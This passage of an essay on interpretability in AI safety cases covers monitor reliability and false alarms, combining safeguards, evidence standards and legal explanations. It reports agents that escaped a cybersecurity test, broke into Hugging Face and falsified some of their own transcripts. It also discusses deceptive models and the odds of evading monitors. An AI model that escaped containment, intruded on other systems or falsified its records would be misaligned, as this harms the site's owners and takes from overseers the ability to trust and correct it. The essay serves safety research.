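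Anthropic also uses evidence from model internals to detect misbehaviour. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of its production monitors, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Simpler tools may be good enough for some monitoring. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

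A monitor that is useful for screening actions can still raise too many false alarms to justify withdrawing a model. Suppose AI agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day alongside the nine real ones. The developer could pass all of these to a slower, more careful check. But under a rule like the one in Grosse's sketch, which withdraws a model after a handful of alarms, false alarms alone would get a well-behaved model withdrawn on its first day.

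Interpretability is only a small part of a full safety case. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. The report took six months, required information from hundreds of people, and examined nine representative routes to catastrophic harm in about 60 pages. Bowman found that the usual division of safety arguments into capability, alignment and control did not suit current models well, partly because they can already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them.

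### How much to rely on it

Nanda once thought that interpretability might be the only realistic way to make powerful AI systems reliably safe. The argument is that a deceptive model can output whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. He now thinks people who make this argument hold behavioural methods to a higher standard than interpretability. Interpretability has problems too, and superposition makes them all worse. Its tools make errors, researchers usually have no known right answer to check the results against, and they can't easily show that they have missed nothing.

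Nanda uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that any current line of research will achieve this for superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. A commenter pointed out that a probe built by Apollo Research had detected strategic deception with 95 to 99 percent accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could exceed 99 percent on unfamiliar data from new generations of models. He is less sure about what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

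Nanda thinks developers should keep working on interpretability and combine it with other imperfect safeguards, including monitors that read a model's written reasoning, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and questions put to many copies of a model to see whether their answers conflict. Interpretability could catch problems that these miss. In a passage that Henry (2026) quotes in *Whatever the Odds*, Nanda says interpretability may be able to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little."

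The value of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail in the same cases. If a behavioural test and a test of the model's internals each miss 10 percent of problems independently, together they miss 1 percent. If they miss the same problems, adding the internal test catches nothing new. Auditing games could measure this overlap if the organisers reported which planted problems each method found, not only how many.

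The strongest argument for relying more on interpretability is that some dangerous models may be impossible to identify by their behavior in tests. A dangerous model may answer differently from a safe one only on inputs that testers never try, and then no analysis of the test answers can separate the two. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) for understanding how AI systems work before they become overwhelmingly powerful. The argument has become more pressing since then, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

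*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) finds further support in an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The independent investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. They found that the agents had researched ways to falsify their transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful small falsifications. Their 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. Evidence from inside the model would have been valuable because the agents had not written it.

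But OpenAI said that its existing monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. The most obvious missing safeguard was therefore behavioural. Google DeepMind also holds that most interpretability methods struggle with long, agentic tasks, so it is doubtful that the investigators could have learned much from the activations with the tools they had.

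These positions are largely compatible. If text-based methods are getting worse, developers have more reason to invest in interpretability, but that doesn't make its results more reliable. A commenter who works on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are misaligned, also doubted that evidence from inside a model could convince other people that the model was deceptive. A developer would probably need to use that evidence to look for the bad behaviour and then demonstrate the behaviour itself.

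### Matching the tests to the role

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability could be used to evaluate models if its claims met scientific standards. They propose a different standard for each use. To fix a known fault, researchers need a falsifiable claim about its cause. To detect a faulty mechanism behind answers that look fine, they need a finding that others can reproduce on new data. To anticipate failures, they need explanations that make correct predictions.

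Lee and colleagues illustrate the need for new data with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose a neuron causes this choice, and every doctor in the data is a man. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be evidence of bias, or to men, which would not. Collecting more examples of the same kind would not show which is true. The researchers need sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs. Lee and colleagues also cite an SAE feature for refusing requests, which researchers found in chat data and which did not carry over to ordinary web text.

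A safety case needs similar tests, but the most important ones depend on what the evidence is for.

| Role | What the developer claims | Tests it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Showing absence | The model has no mechanism of a stated kind | A blind search of many varied planted problems and clean models, with an upper bound on the miss rate. Some of the problems should come from people trying to defeat the search |
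| Detecting misbehaviour | The monitor catches a stated share of it in real use | Miss and false-alarm rates on realistic data, at a threshold fixed in advance, compared with a simple probe and a monitor that reads text |
| Corroborating a behavioural test | The model behaved well for the reason the developer gives | An intervention on the supposed cause, compared with random interventions of the same size, and correct predictions about new prompts |

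The three roles tolerate very different amounts of error. A tool that finds only half of all planted problems is almost useless for showing that a model has no problems, because a clean result would be weak evidence. The same tool could be valuable to an investigator who can check its leads. A monitor falls in between. If it has an independent 50 percent chance of catching each harmful act, a model that needs five such acts to cause serious damage has only about a 3 percent chance of escaping detection. In practice the chances won't be independent, since a monitor that misses one act will often miss similar ones.

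Corroboration needs less than a full account of the model, but it still needs controls. Subtracting a supposed "awareness of testing" direction might make a model misbehave only because it damages the model. Researchers should check whether random directions of the same size have the same effect, and whether the model can still do ordinary tasks.

A safety case has to say which version of the model the tests cover. In the comments on his post, Nanda said that he would expect interpretability tools to break only if developers trained the model further using a sizeable fraction of the original training compute. Developers could then repeat steps such as training an SAE. His prediction seems plausible for ordinary updates, and developers can test it by rerunning the planted problems after each one. Another commenter worried about future models that learn continuously while in use, because any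 interpretation of them might soon be out of date. Nanda thought that developers with the resources for such constant training would also have the resources to keep updating their tools.

### Should legal documentation meet the same standard?

The EU's AI Act requires documentation of high-risk systems. Article 86 also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. Mahale argues that an audit is worth commissioning only because two auditors would reach the same conclusion, so the proposed filing criterion requires most defensible analyses to agree.

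Requiring analyses to agree is reasonable for a description that a company files as fact, but it could be dangerous in a safety case. Suppose five auditors examine a model, and one of them finds a hidden objective and gets the model to act on it. The other four find nothing. If the criterion tolerates 20 percent disagreement, the company could file the statement that the model has no hidden objective, because four of the five analyses support it. In a safety case, the one confirmed finding should override the four analyses that found nothing.

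An explanation for someone affected by a decision has a different purpose. If a bank refuses someone a loan, they probably want to know which facts about them counted and whether a different income would have changed the answer. They can't learn this from being told that a circuit is "mainly in the early layers", even if every analyst agrees that it is. The bank could answer more directly by changing details of the application and running the system again.

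For both legal descriptions and safety claims, analysts should compare their results with suitable controls, state their assumptions, and report how many analyses they tried. Beyond that, a legal description mainly needs evidence that another competent analyst would produce a compatible one, while a safety claim also needs an estimate of how often the method misses a real danger.
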